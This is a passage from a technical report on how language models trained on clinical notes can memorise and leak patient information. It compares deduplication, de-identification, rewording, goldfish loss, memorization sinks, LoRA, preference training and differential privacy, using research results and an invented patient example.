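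Deduplication shrinks the corpus, so the same sampling weight means more passes over it and can put back more repetition than the developer intended. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks*, used the suffix-array method on about four million intensive-care notes from Boston and New York. Removing all the duplicated sentences they found cut the corpus by 41%, from 1.90 billion tokens to 1.12 billion.

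If 41% of the hospital's billion tokens were also duplicates, removing them would leave 590 million. A 500-billion-token run that gives the notes a weight of 4% would still draw 20 billion tokens from them, so the number of passes would rise from 20 to 34. The table shows how often the model would train on a passage in each case.

| Notes containing the passage | All notes, weight 4% | Deduplicated notes, weight 4% | Deduplicated notes, weight 2.4% |
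|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 34 | 20 |
| 5 | 100 | 34 | 20 |
| 14 | 280 | 34 | 20 |

At a fixed weight, deduplication moves training from copied passages to passages that occur only once, while the total amount of training on the notes stays the same. This helps a patient whose history recurs in 14 notes, but a patient whose abortion appears in a single note is more exposed than before. The developer can avoid this by lowering the weight to about 2.4%, which keeps the number of passes at 20. Lowering the weight also makes sense for performance, because the original weight would result in 34 passes, well beyond the 15 to 20 that Sedova and colleagues found useful.

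Even 20 repetitions may be too many, since membership inference on the Hubble biographies already worked well at 16 copies for the larger model.

Hartmann and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that deduplication might work against the common practice of training for more epochs on trusted sources. There is a small sign of the same effect in the web results. When Lee and colleagues trained for a second epoch, the share of copied output rose from 0.19% to 0.26% for the model trained on a corpus deduplicated by whole-document matching, and from 0.14% to 0.17% for the one deduplicated by exact matching. Each figure comes from a single training run, so part of the change could be chance.

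### Copies with small edits

Clinicians often change a date or a dose when they paste a paragraph, and standard deduplication can miss the edited copy. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested whether such edits also prevent memorization. They generated 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens and inserted ten versions of each into a collection of public-domain books. One version was the original, and the other nine each had some tokens replaced at random positions. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books for one epoch, then tested whether membership inference could distinguish the original passages from 100 others that the model had never trained on.

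| Tokens replaced in each copy | Membership AUROC | Longest run shared by two versions |
|---|---|---|
| None (ten exact copies) | 0.90 | 100 tokens |
| 4 | 0.87 | 61 tokens |
| 8 | 0.84 | 42 tokens |
| 16 | 0.78 | 26 tokens |
| 32 | 0.68 | 14 tokens |
| Only one copy, unedited | 0.59 | none |

With eight tokens replaced, the longest run any two versions shared was typically under 50 tokens, so the standard threshold would usually leave all ten versions in the corpus. The model still memorized the passage nearly as well as it did from exact copies. Even with about a third of the tokens replaced, the attack worked better than after a single exact copy.

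*The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, measured how much edited copies add to memorization. Across four models of roughly one to three billion parameters, a copy with 10% of its tokens replaced added 0.60 to 0.65 times as much memorization as an exact copy. A copy with half its tokens replaced added 0.13 to 0.19 times as much. Memorization depended mostly on overlap in wording, and copies that kept the meaning but changed the words added much less. Edited copies raised the risk of extraction in a similar way.

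Suppose Ms. Dallimore's history is 100 tokens long, and each of her 14 notes contains a version with ten tokens changed. The first version counts as one exact copy and the other 13 count as 0.6 each, for a total of about 8.8. Over 20 passes, that is about 176 repetitions, compared with 280 if the copies were identical and 20 if the history appeared once.

This estimate assumes that clinicians' edits are spread through the paragraph, as edits were in the experiments. In real notes, the changes may cluster around dates and test results, leaving longer identical stretches that exact matching can find. Because each clinician edits the latest version, the first and last notes may differ more than any two consecutive ones.

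A lower threshold would catch more edited copies but would also delete more useful text and leave gaps in the documents. Comparing passages by the number of edits between them would be more precise, but it takes a lot of computation for a web-scale corpus. A hospital can reduce that computation because it knows which notes belong to the same patient and can limit the comparison to one chart at a time.

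### Copies in one chart and templates across charts

TRACE, a method from Cahoon and colleagues, uses this advantage. Epic's records system, from a large US supplier, logs the templates and earlier notes from which each note was assembled. TRACE compares the note with each of these sources. It finds the longest passage they share, then searches the text on either side for further matches, so a small edit splits a copied paragraph into two matches instead of hiding it. TRACE ignores matches shorter than 50 characters.

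A second step, for notes without such logs, treats any sentence or paragraph that appears in more than five patients' records as a template and deletes it everywhere. If text repeats within one patient's record, TRACE treats the repeats as copies and keeps only the first occurrence. The review-of-systems line in the invented note would probably disappear from the corpus. The lithium sentence has only about 45 characters, not counting spaces, so this step would remove its copies only where the whole paragraph matched.

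Deleting templated text mainly saves computation, whereas deleting text copied within one chart reduces the repetition of a particular patient's facts. A hospital concerned about leakage should therefore prioritize removing these copies, even if templates are easier to remove.

In a sample of 1,000 Stanford patients, TRACE removed 47.3% of the text, and copies within a chart accounted for about 80% of the characters it flagged. Landi and colleagues attributed only about 15% of the clinically relevant duplicates in their intensive-care notes to copy-forward, so much of the text they removed was probably standard wording found in many patients' notes. A hospital would need to measure the duplication in its own notes before deciding how much protection to expect.

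Most of the reduction in corpus size came from removing duplicated text with clinical meaning. When Landi and colleagues removed only repetitions within a single note and sentences with no clinical content, such as a doctor's statement that they had reviewed the images, the corpus shrank by just 1.6%.

### What is lost with the copies

Clinicians copy text partly because each visit requires a new document. Steinkamp and colleagues argue that copying is also the main way to keep facts that are still true visible in a record few clinicians have time to read. If deduplication keeps only the first mention of Ms. Dallimore's lithium, her 13 later notes no longer contain it. If one of them describes a tremor, a common side effect of lithium, the model will train on the symptom without its likely cause.

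Deduplication also removes information about how long a condition or treatment lasted. *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* points out that a repeated statement may show that a condition is continuing. Once the copies are gone, a model cannot tell whether a patient stopped taking lithium or a filter deleted later mentions of it. This matters most for tasks that depend on the order of events. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026), which concerns decisions about mechanical ventilation, argues that earlier work on redundancy had not addressed how to separate repeated text from new text in such tasks.

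Copying text from one clinical note to another spreads mistakes. *From Sentiment to Signal* cites a hospital audit in which 58% of the notes with copied content contained documentation errors. Keeping only one copy limits how often the model trains on an error, but keeping the first version may preserve a fact that a later note corrected.

Studies of clinical prediction have generally found that removing duplicate text does little harm. Liu, Capurro and colleagues (2022), in *"Note Bloat" Impacts Deep Learning-Based NLP Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks*, tested two deduplication methods on four prediction tasks. Performance usually changed little and sometimes improved significantly. They also found that adding duplicate text to a patient's notes could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

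Cahoon and colleagues found similar results with newer models. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Using notes shortened by TRACE changed the average F1 for extracting facts from charts by −0.009 in one group of patients and +0.004 in another. For predicting outcomes such as readmission, the changes ranged from −0.011 to +0.018. Although the averages changed little, the types of errors shifted for some outcomes. With shortened notes, the model caught more of the patients who were readmitted but also raised more false alarms, while for severe bleeding after childbirth it caught fewer cases and raised fewer false alarms. The shortened charts also used about 220,000 fewer tokens per patient on average, which lowers the cost of using a model on them.

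These tests changed the notes a model reads when making a prediction, or the notes used to train a small classifier. They did not change a language model's training text, which Cahoon and colleagues list as future work. Landi and colleagues came closer by continuing to train two masked language models on samples of 20,000 notes. Models trained on fully deduplicated notes were worse at predicting the original notes, with perplexity (the exponential of the loss) up to 9.7% higher for one model and 4.7% higher for the other. They had not necessarily learned less medicine, because the original notes contain many copied sentences that are easier to predict after training on the copies. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern with duplicated web text.

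On a task of identifying patients' smoking status, full deduplication raised F1 by up to about 1.5%. The test set had only 104 notes, so that gain might amount to one or two more correct answers. Neither clinical team tested whether deduplicating the training notes reduced how much patient information someone could extract.

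## Removing identifiers, rewriting the text and changing the training objective

Deduplication removes accidental copies but does not reduce the number of passes a developer deliberately makes over the corpus. A developer who wants to keep those passes can try to make each one less revealing by removing identifiers from the notes, rewording the notes so that the model rarely trains on the same text twice, or changing the training objective so that the model stores less about any one record.

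### Removing identifiers

De-identification means removing or replacing the details that point to a person. Under HIPAA's Safe Harbor method, a hospital must remove 18 categories of identifier that relate to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

- names
- places smaller than a state, apart from the first three digits of most ZIP codes
- dates more specific than a year, and ages over 89
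- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or license numbers
- vehicle identifiers and device identifiers
- web addresses and IP addresses
- biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

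In the invented note, Safe Harbor would remove Ms. Dallimore's name, the name of the practice, and the day and month of her birth and visit. It would probably leave the facts that she is a church organist, was born in 1971, fell from a ladder, and has taken lithium for bipolar disorder since 2009. Safe Harbor's last category might cover "church organist" in a small town, but software that looks for names and dates would miss it.

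Hospitals have too many notes to de-identify by hand. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) describes two decades of automated methods. Some tools match text against patterns and dictionaries, such as lists of surnames. Others use neural models that learn from annotated notes to recognize identifiers in context. Language models can also find identifiers, but data agreements and hospital policies often forbid sending notes to the strongest ones, which run on outside companies' servers.

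If a de-identification tool catches every mention of a patient's name, the model can't learn to link the name to a history, and an attack that starts from an appointment reminder should mostly fail. But *De-identification is not enough* (Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) points out that automated tools still miss some identifiers and that some do well on one dataset and poorly on another. Suppose a tool catches 99% of names and its misses are random. Ms. Dallimore's name appears twice in each of her 14 notes, so the chance of missing at least one of the 28 mentions is about 25%. With 20 passes over the corpus, the model would train on each missed mention 20 times. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that incorrect de-identification may also change clinically relevant facts, as might happen if a tool mistook "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's disease" for a surname.

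### What survives de-identification

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much an attacker could infer from de-identified patient notes. They de-identified 222,949 notes from NYU Langone with Philter, a widely used rule-based tool. They then fine-tuned BERT to predict six attributes: the patient's sex, borough, insurance type and neighborhood income level, and the year and month of the note. The simulated attacker looked up patients with the predicted attributes in a database of the whole patient population and picked one at random.

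At best, the attack identified the right patient 0.34% of the time, compared with 0.0091% for an attacker who guessed the most common value of each attribute. In a dataset the size of MIMIC-IV, 0.34% would be about 170 people. The attacker needs a lot, including notes with known attributes to train on and a complete list of patients. But the attack also picks at random from the patients who match, ignoring anything else the attacker knows, such as that the patient plays the organ.

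Most of the information about where patients lived was outside the identifiers. The model predicted a patient's borough with an AUROC of 82.8% from the original notes and 78.4% from the de-identified ones. The diagnosis alone gave 58.6%. Some of the signal in the de-identified notes may come from identifiers that Philter missed.

These attacks start from a note, which an attacker can extract from a model. Me-LLaMA, which was trained on de-identified notes, reproduced 30-token runs from 15% of the MIMIC-III documents tested. The attacker could then try to work out whose note a passage came from. This once took expertise and custom engineering, but *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that language-model agents can do much of it by picking out clues and searching public sources.

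De-identification also does little against membership inference, because an attacker with a copy of someone's note can de-identify the copy before testing it. Sarkar and colleagues trained a classifier on 8,066 de-identified discharge summaries to assign diagnosis codes. An attacker with a copy of a note could tell whether it was in the training set with an AUROC of 0.79. The classifier was not a language model, and the test was close to a worst case because the attack learned from known members of the same training set.

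Researchers interpret such results differently. In a study that Sarkar and colleagues discuss, Vakili and Dalianis found that membership inference worked about equally well whether the training notes contained real names or substitutes. They concluded that the attack is a poor measure of the benefit of replacing names. Sarkar and colleagues take the same result as evidence that replacing names does not hide membership. Both conclusions can hold, because replacing a name can stop a model from revealing the name without hiding that the note was in the corpus.

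### When a trained model counts as anonymous

Safe Harbor applies to the notes and sets no test for a model trained on them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, sets out a test for models in *Opinion 28/2024*. It holds that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators should assess each claim of anonymity case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods, and that someone could obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

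The family-practice model would almost certainly fail the test, because a single prompt with appointment details could reveal a diagnosis. De-identifying the notes first would help a developer's case but would not prove it, because the test concerns what people can get out of the model.

Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025), in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, argue that protecting the data used to adapt a general model does not make the final model anonymous, because the general model has already trained on other people's personal data. By this argument, a hospital that adapts a general model might be unable to call the result anonymous even if none of its own patients' records could leak.

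### Rewording the notes

If exact repetition causes verbatim memorization, a developer could try to prevent it by having a language model reword each note before every training pass. Wei and colleagues tested something close to this in the Hubble project by replacing the identical copies of each invented biography with different paraphrases. They checked automatically that every paraphrase still contained every personal detail, then repeated the 100-billion-token training runs at both model sizes.

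Personal details could still be recovered from models trained on paraphrases. When the attacker knew everything about a person except one detail and chose the answer from a list, accuracy on the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 100% with exact copies to 89% with paraphrases. When the attacker knew only the name and the number of copies was high, the attacker recovered more details from the model trained on paraphrases than from the one trained on exact copies. Wei and colleagues suggest that varied wording builds a stronger memory of the facts. The effect depended on model size and the type of attack, and the 1-billion-parameter model did not reveal details when it had to write the answer itself.

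Rewording could turn the sentence about Ms. Dallimore's lithium into "bipolar disorder, on lithium since 2009" in one pass and "long-term lithium for bipolar illness" in the next. A test for 30-token copying would show an improvement, but someone who knew only her name might learn her diagnosis more easily. Rewording makes sense only after the hospital has removed the names, and tests for verbatim copying alone can't show whether the rewording has worked.

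Rewording may also remove what the developer wants the model to learn. In the same experiment, which did not involve clinical notes, models trained on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, answered the original questions no better than chance.

Sarkar and colleagues extracted up to 1,000 key phrases from each real discharge summary and had GPT-3.5 write a new note containing them in the same order. They trained a diagnosis-code classifier on the synthetic notes, then tried to detect whose real notes had been used to create them.

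| Training notes | Diagnosis coding (F1) | Membership inference (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,033 real notes | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Synthetic versions of the same notes | 0.66–0.68 | 0.71–0.74 |

The synthetic notes were nearly as useful as the real ones and nearly as revealing, probably because each kept the distinctive phrases of one patient's record. Unlike training a generator with differential privacy, this method puts no formal limit on how much private information can leak.

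### Leaving identifiers out of the loss

A developer can leave identifiers in the text but never train the model to predict them. Boutet and colleagues did this with three masked language models of 66 million to 340 million parameters, using hospital discharge summaries. Training hides some words for the model to predict, but their method never hides direct identifiers, such as names and dates, or words that occur in only one patient's records, which they treat as indirect identifiers. The model can still use all these words as context when it predicts others.

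Excluding these words does little harm because they are rare. About 60% of the distinct words in the corpus occurred in only one patient's records, but they made up less than 3% of the text. The largest model scored the same as with ordinary training on two classification tasks, identifying obesity-related conditions (F1 of 0.86) and smoking status (F1 of 0.60).

To test for leakage, the team counted how many of each patient's single-patient words the model would predict. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of patients outside the training data, this attack identified 31% of training patients after ordinary training of the largest model, 27% when the team had replaced direct identifiers with "X", and about 2% with the new method. But the attack relies on the same words that the new method avoids teaching, so an attack based on the model's loss over the whole note might identify more patients.

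The protection also depends on which words are rare. "Dallimore" might occur in only one patient's records, but "lithium" and "bipolar" occur in many, so the model would still learn to predict them. Boutet and colleagues did not test generative models. If the loss skips the name but the name stays in the text, a generative model still learns what follows it. An attacker who knows the name could then prompt with it and get the patient's history. Deleting or replacing the name before training breaks the link between the name and the history.

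### Goldfish loss

Goldfish loss hides part of every passage from the training objective, whether or not the passage looks sensitive. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024) defines it as

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here Gᵢ is 0 for a dropped token and 1 for a kept one, and |G| is the number of tokens kept. The method drops about one token in every k, using a fixed calculation on the few tokens just before each position, so it drops the same tokens each time a passage is repeated. The model still reads the dropped tokens as context but never learns to predict them in that passage, so it has to guess them when reproducing it.

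Suppose k is 4, so that a run of 50 tokens has about 12 gaps, and the model has memorized the other tokens perfectly. If it gives each missing token a probability of 0.64, as the family-practice model did for the typical token in unfamiliar notes, the chance of sampling the whole run correctly is 0.64¹², or about 0.5%. A model that always picks its most probable token would do better, and templated text would often still be reproduced because its gaps are easy to guess.

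Goldfish loss greatly reduces verbatim copying. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on book passages repeated 128 times could continue most of them almost word for word, with an overlap score above 0.95 out of 1. With goldfish loss, the score stayed below 0.4. Dropping 2% of the tokens did not lower performance on standard benchmarks. *Democratizing AI* (2025) used goldfish loss in continued training on Wikipedia with models of 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, dropping half the tokens. Exact copying fell to about the level for control text. It rose slightly as the larger model trained, probably because that model had already memorized some of the dropped tokens during pretraining.

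This loss would have two weaknesses on clinical notes. First, a sensitive fact can be a single word, and at k = 4 there is a 75% chance that the loss includes "lithium" in any given passage and trains the model on it in every pass. Second, copying notes forward raises the chance that the model trains on the word at least once. If the choice of which tokens to drop depends on the previous 13 tokens, as in the Wikipedia experiment, and clinicians change the text just before the lithium sentence, the loss may drop "lithium" in one note and include it in the next.

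Dropping tokens from the loss also does more harm when data are scarce. The same tokens are dropped each time a passage is repeated, so more repetition can't make up for them. At k = 2, about half of the hospital's billion tokens would never serve as prediction targets.

### Memorization sinks

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, let the model memorize, but try to confine what it memorizes to neurons that they can delete afterwards. They divide the neurons in each layer into a shared group, which is active for all text, and a pool of "sink" neurons. Each document always activates its own subset of the pool. Other documents rarely change those neurons, so what is specific to the document builds up there. General patterns build up in the shared neurons because they occur in many documents.

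Their larger experiment resembles upsampling a scarce corpus. The team trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on one or two billion tokens of mostly web text, mixed with 5,000 short children's stories that were repeated during training. After ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on held-out stories. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of this gap. The model still predicted new stories about as well as one trained normally with repetition, and better than one that had seen each story only once.

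Of the methods here, this one has the most direct evidence that a developer can keep the benefit of repetition while reducing memorization. But in the family-practice model, closing half the gap would only lower the probability of the typical training token from 0.89 to about 0.76, still well above the 0.64 for unfamiliar notes. Ghosal and colleagues did not try to extract any text, which they list as future work.

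The method also depends on recognizing repeated text. In the larger experiment, a document's subset of sinks depended on its exact tokens, so Ms. Dallimore's 14 notes would use 14 different subsets. The lithium sentence that appears in all of them could still be memorized in the shared neurons. Assigning sinks by patient might solve this. The team suggests other groupings could work but did not test them.

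Deleting memorized text from an ordinary model is harder. The same team found that removing the neurons responsible did more damage when the memorized text was natural prose than when it was a random string. Tests with random canaries may therefore underestimate how hard it is to remove a patient's note.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how much of the model can change. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a small correction. The new matrix is W₀ + αBA, where B and A are narrow matrices of rank r and α scales the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

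In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning of GPT-2 models on scientific papers. They included each paper up to 20 times and trained for 10 epochs, so the model saw some papers 200 times. They then checked 1,000 generated samples with plagiarism-detection software. It flagged more than half of the samples as reworded copies after full fine-tuning at the highest repetition, but almost none after LoRA. Task scores were only slightly lower with LoRA.

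They also trained on an online collection of patients' questions and doctors' answers. No sample from GPT-2 trained with LoRA reached their threshold for strong similarity to the training text. But the scores for GPT-2's answers barely improved under any method, so it may have leaked little because it learned little. Small versions of Llama 3 did improve with LoRA, and the 8-billion-parameter version produced fewer than five samples above the threshold.

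The main weakness of Wang and Li's study is its attack, which let the model write freely from a start-of-text marker, so no prompt pointed to a particular record. Li, Huang and colleagues prompted LoRA-trained models with the openings of medical examples and did recover long runs of training text. Low-rank training slows memorization, but a model can still memorize a small corpus over many passes.

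### Training a model not to recite

Developers can also act after the model has memorized the text. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 8B with passages from a web corpus, collected the 16,000 that it continued most faithfully, and had another model paraphrase each one. They then used preference training to raise the probability that Llama assigns to each paraphrase relative to the original.

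Preference training reduced the share of test passages from books that the model could largely reproduce from 15.6% to 1.6%, and the share of web passages from 33.4% to 21.6%. Continued training on the paraphrases lowered these shares only to 11.8% and 31.9%. Preference training also lowered the model's scores by 2.8 points on a knowledge test, 4.5 on mathematics and 3.5 on reasoning, and reduced its recall of famous quotations from 26.5% to 1.5%.

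A second version shows that the text was still in the model. The team trained a chat model to copy or avoid copying depending on a line in its instructions, and mixed in general preference data to protect its other skills. With copying allowed, the model recalled 27.5% of quotations, compared with 28.0% before. With copying discouraged, its reproduction of web passages fell from 19.9% to 7.6%. A hospital might get some protection by running such a model behind its own interface, but if it released the parameters, others could change the instructions or fine-tune the model further. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not target memorized content that the model rewords, which is how a diagnosis would often leak.

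### How the training methods were tested

| Method | Largest model | Patient text | Test for leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier masking | 340 million parameters | Hospital discharge summaries | Whether the model predicts words unique to one patient |
| Goldfish loss | 405 billion | None | Continuing passages from the training text |
| Memorization sinks | 1.7 billion | None | Loss on repeated and held-out stories |
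| LoRA | 8 billion | Online questions to doctors | Similarity of freely generated text |
| Preference training | 8 billion | None | Continuing book and web passages, and overlap in creative writing |

None of these tests matches the attack that worked best on the family-practice notes, where the prompt was a patient's appointment details and a diagnosis counted as leaked however it was worded. Hospitals could run that test on a model trained with any of the five methods if they kept some patients out of training for comparison. They could also combine the methods with removing names and birth dates, the only step described here that takes away the details such a prompt relies on.

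## What differential privacy guarantees when records are repeated

Leakage tests can rule out only the attacks that someone thought to run. Differential privacy (DP) sets a mathematical limit on leakage that applies to every prompt and every attacker, including one who has the model's parameters. The limit covers one unit of training data at a time, so if a developer protects each note separately, a patient whose history appears in 14 notes gets a much weaker guarantee.

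### The definition

DP is a property of a training procedure. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one unit of data, such as a note, is present in only one of them. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could lead to many different models. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard definition. A procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

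Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must hold with either dataset on the left. An outcome can be anything someone later learns from the model, such as the answer it gives when prompted with Ms. Dallimore's name and birth date. Including her note can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. The factor e^ε is about 7.4 at ε = 2 and about 3,000 at ε = 8. Developers keep δ tiny because a procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would still satisfy the definition.

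Suppose a model trained without a patient's note would attribute bipolar disorder to her in 4% of its answers, because about 4% of the patients in the family-practice collection have the diagnosis. At ε = 2, training on the note could raise that share to about 30% at most, though the actual share may be much lower. Differential privacy also allows the model to learn that patients on lithium often have bipolar disorder, since that pattern appears in many other patients' notes.

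### How DP-SGD works

Developers usually train with DP by modifying stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm. For each batch of text, SGD computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that determines how to change the parameters to lower the loss. The private version, DP-SGD, works as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a random batch. In Poisson sampling, each example joins the batch with the same probability q, independently of the others. With N examples and an average batch size of B, q = B / N.
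2. It computes a separate gradient for each example and shortens any that is longer than a limit C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and one of length 0.6 stays as it is. This step is known as clipping.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ × C to every number in the total, and divides by B. The factor σ is the noise multiplier.
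4. It updates the parameters with this noisy average and repeats the process for T steps.

Privacy accounting calculates ε from q, σ and T for a chosen δ. In practice, developers choose ε first and use accounting software to find the σ they need.

A training example with an unusual detail, such as a rare surname, tends to produce a large gradient. Clipping limits that gradient so the example cannot move the model more than any other example can, and the added noise then hides whether the gradient was included in the total.

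Clipping without noise gives no guarantee. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested clipping and noise separately in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models of one to two billion parameters for three epochs and planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data, each between 1 and 50 times. They prompted the models with the text that came just before each address or number. With neither clipping nor noise, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 64% of the details that appeared 10 times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. Clipping alone cut the share at 20 copies to 39%, but the model still reproduced every detail that appeared 50 times. In Gemma 3 1B, clipping raised the share at 50 copies from 62% to 83%.

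### Passes and copies

DP-SGD's guarantee covers all passes over the corpus together. The accounting software adds up the privacy loss from every step that might include a note. If a developer doubles the number of passes at the same batch size, the number of steps T doubles, and they must add more noise to keep the same ε.

If a note appears twice in the corpus, the privacy accounting software counts the copies as two notes, each with its own guarantee. That guarantee compares training on both copies with training on only one, and the model can learn the note's content in either case.

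This matters for upsampling because a developer can repeat a corpus either way. Suppose the hospital wants ten passes over its notes. It could keep one copy of each note and have DP-SGD draw it about ten times, and ε would cover all ten. It could also put ten copies of each note into the training mixture and make one pass over it. The model would still train on each note about ten times, but the reported ε would cover only one copy. At the same batch size and noise, the ε for the mixture would be lower, so the less protective design would appear more private.

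### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, is a large-scale example of both kinds of repetition. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), describes pretraining the model from scratch with DP-SGD on 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. The team weighted the data sources differently because they varied in quality, so a document could enter the mixture up to seven times, although documents from most sources entered fewer than three times.

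The team then cut and packed the documents into sequences of 1,024 tokens, so one sequence could hold several short documents and a long document could span several sequences. Training ran for 100,000 steps, or about four expected passes over the mixture. Batches averaged about 518,000 sequences, and the noise multiplier was 0.614.

The resulting guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. The report warns that this guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate privacy units. If the 13 trillion tokens include the repeated documents, the model trained about 29 times on the text of a document with seven copies. The guarantee covers the roughly four appearances of each copy, but it does not cover all seven copies as a single unit.

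To look for memorization, the team prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million sampled training passages and compared its next 50 tokens with the original text. They found no exact matches and no near matches (within a 10% edit distance). The same test detected memorization in every earlier Gemma model trained without DP.

The private model scored well below Gemma 3 1B, a newer model of the same size that Google trained without DP. Its scores were closer to those of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

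| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (reasoning about social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not reported |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on factual questions. This is expected because DP limits what a model can learn from any one sequence, and many facts appear in few places. DP does not explain the whole gap, since VaultGemma also used an older architecture and training recipe.

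### The guarantee for seven copies

A method called group privacy converts a guarantee for one unit into a guarantee for several. Imagine removing seven copies of a sequence one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so all seven can change it by a factor of at most e^(7ε). The allowances for δ also accumulate, and the later ones grow with the earlier factors. For k copies, the guarantee is

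ε_k = k × ε

δ_k = δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

For VaultGemma, this gives:

| Copies | Bound on ε | Largest change in probability | Bound on δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 times | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 4 | 55 times | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 4 | 8 | 3,000 times | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million times | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

In the bipolar example, the ceiling rises from 30% for one copy to 98% for two. With seven copies, the guarantee places almost no limit on what the model could reveal about a diagnosis.

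Differential privacy still protects repeated secrets if they are hard to guess. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove that, however an attacker prompts the model, the chance of extracting a secret is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it without the model, plus δ. A random nine-digit number has a one-in-a-billion chance of being guessed, so if it appears seven times in the training data, the limit on extraction is about 0.12%. A birth date from the past century has a chance of about 1 in 36,500, and with the same number of copies the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees no protection.

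These figures are worst cases that hold for any DP procedure, because the generic conversion uses only ε and δ. An analysis of DP-SGD that accounts for how it samples can give tighter ones. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) calculates a group's guarantee directly from how many of its members are likely to land in the same batch. In an example with 2,000 steps and a sampling probability of 1%, the group's ε grew roughly in proportion to its size, even when it reached about 50. Existing software based on a generic conversion returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more at σ = 1, because the calculation became numerically unstable.

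*Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024) found that, with modern accounting methods, analyzing a group of records directly gave much stronger guarantees than converting a single-record guarantee afterward. Che and colleagues similarly prove that, when δ = 0, the generic conversion is never exact for two or more copies. At ε = 1, two copies can raise a memorization score that runs from 0 to 1 by at most 0.63, while the generic conversion gives a limit of 0.76.

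Direct accounting would probably tighten VaultGemma's generic bound of 14 considerably. Each batch drew only about one sequence in 25,000, so the chance that any batch in the whole run contained two of the same seven copies was about 0.35%. The technical report includes no figure for groups, but it publishes the batch size, noise multiplier, number of steps and size of the training mixture. Outsiders could calculate a tighter bound from these and the number of copies.

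### Extraction tests on repeated text

VaultGemma's memorization test drew passages uniformly from the training data, so most were probably rare. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi chose passages that models were more likely to have memorized. They used 14,460 sequences of 100 tokens that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection, and prompted the model with the first half of each.

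| Model | Exact match, one attempt | Within 10% edit distance, one attempt | Exact match, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not reported |

VaultGemma reproduced about 30% fewer passages than the two models trained without DP, a much smaller difference than Google's test suggested. The results are consistent with the formal guarantee, which limits the effect of each sequence separately. They do not prove that all the matches came from memory. Google has not published the training data, so Diwan and colleagues could not confirm that it contained these passages, and they had no comparable passages from outside it to measure how predictable the text was. However, the model completed a SHA-1 hash, a string that looks random, from its first half, which is hard to explain except by memorization.

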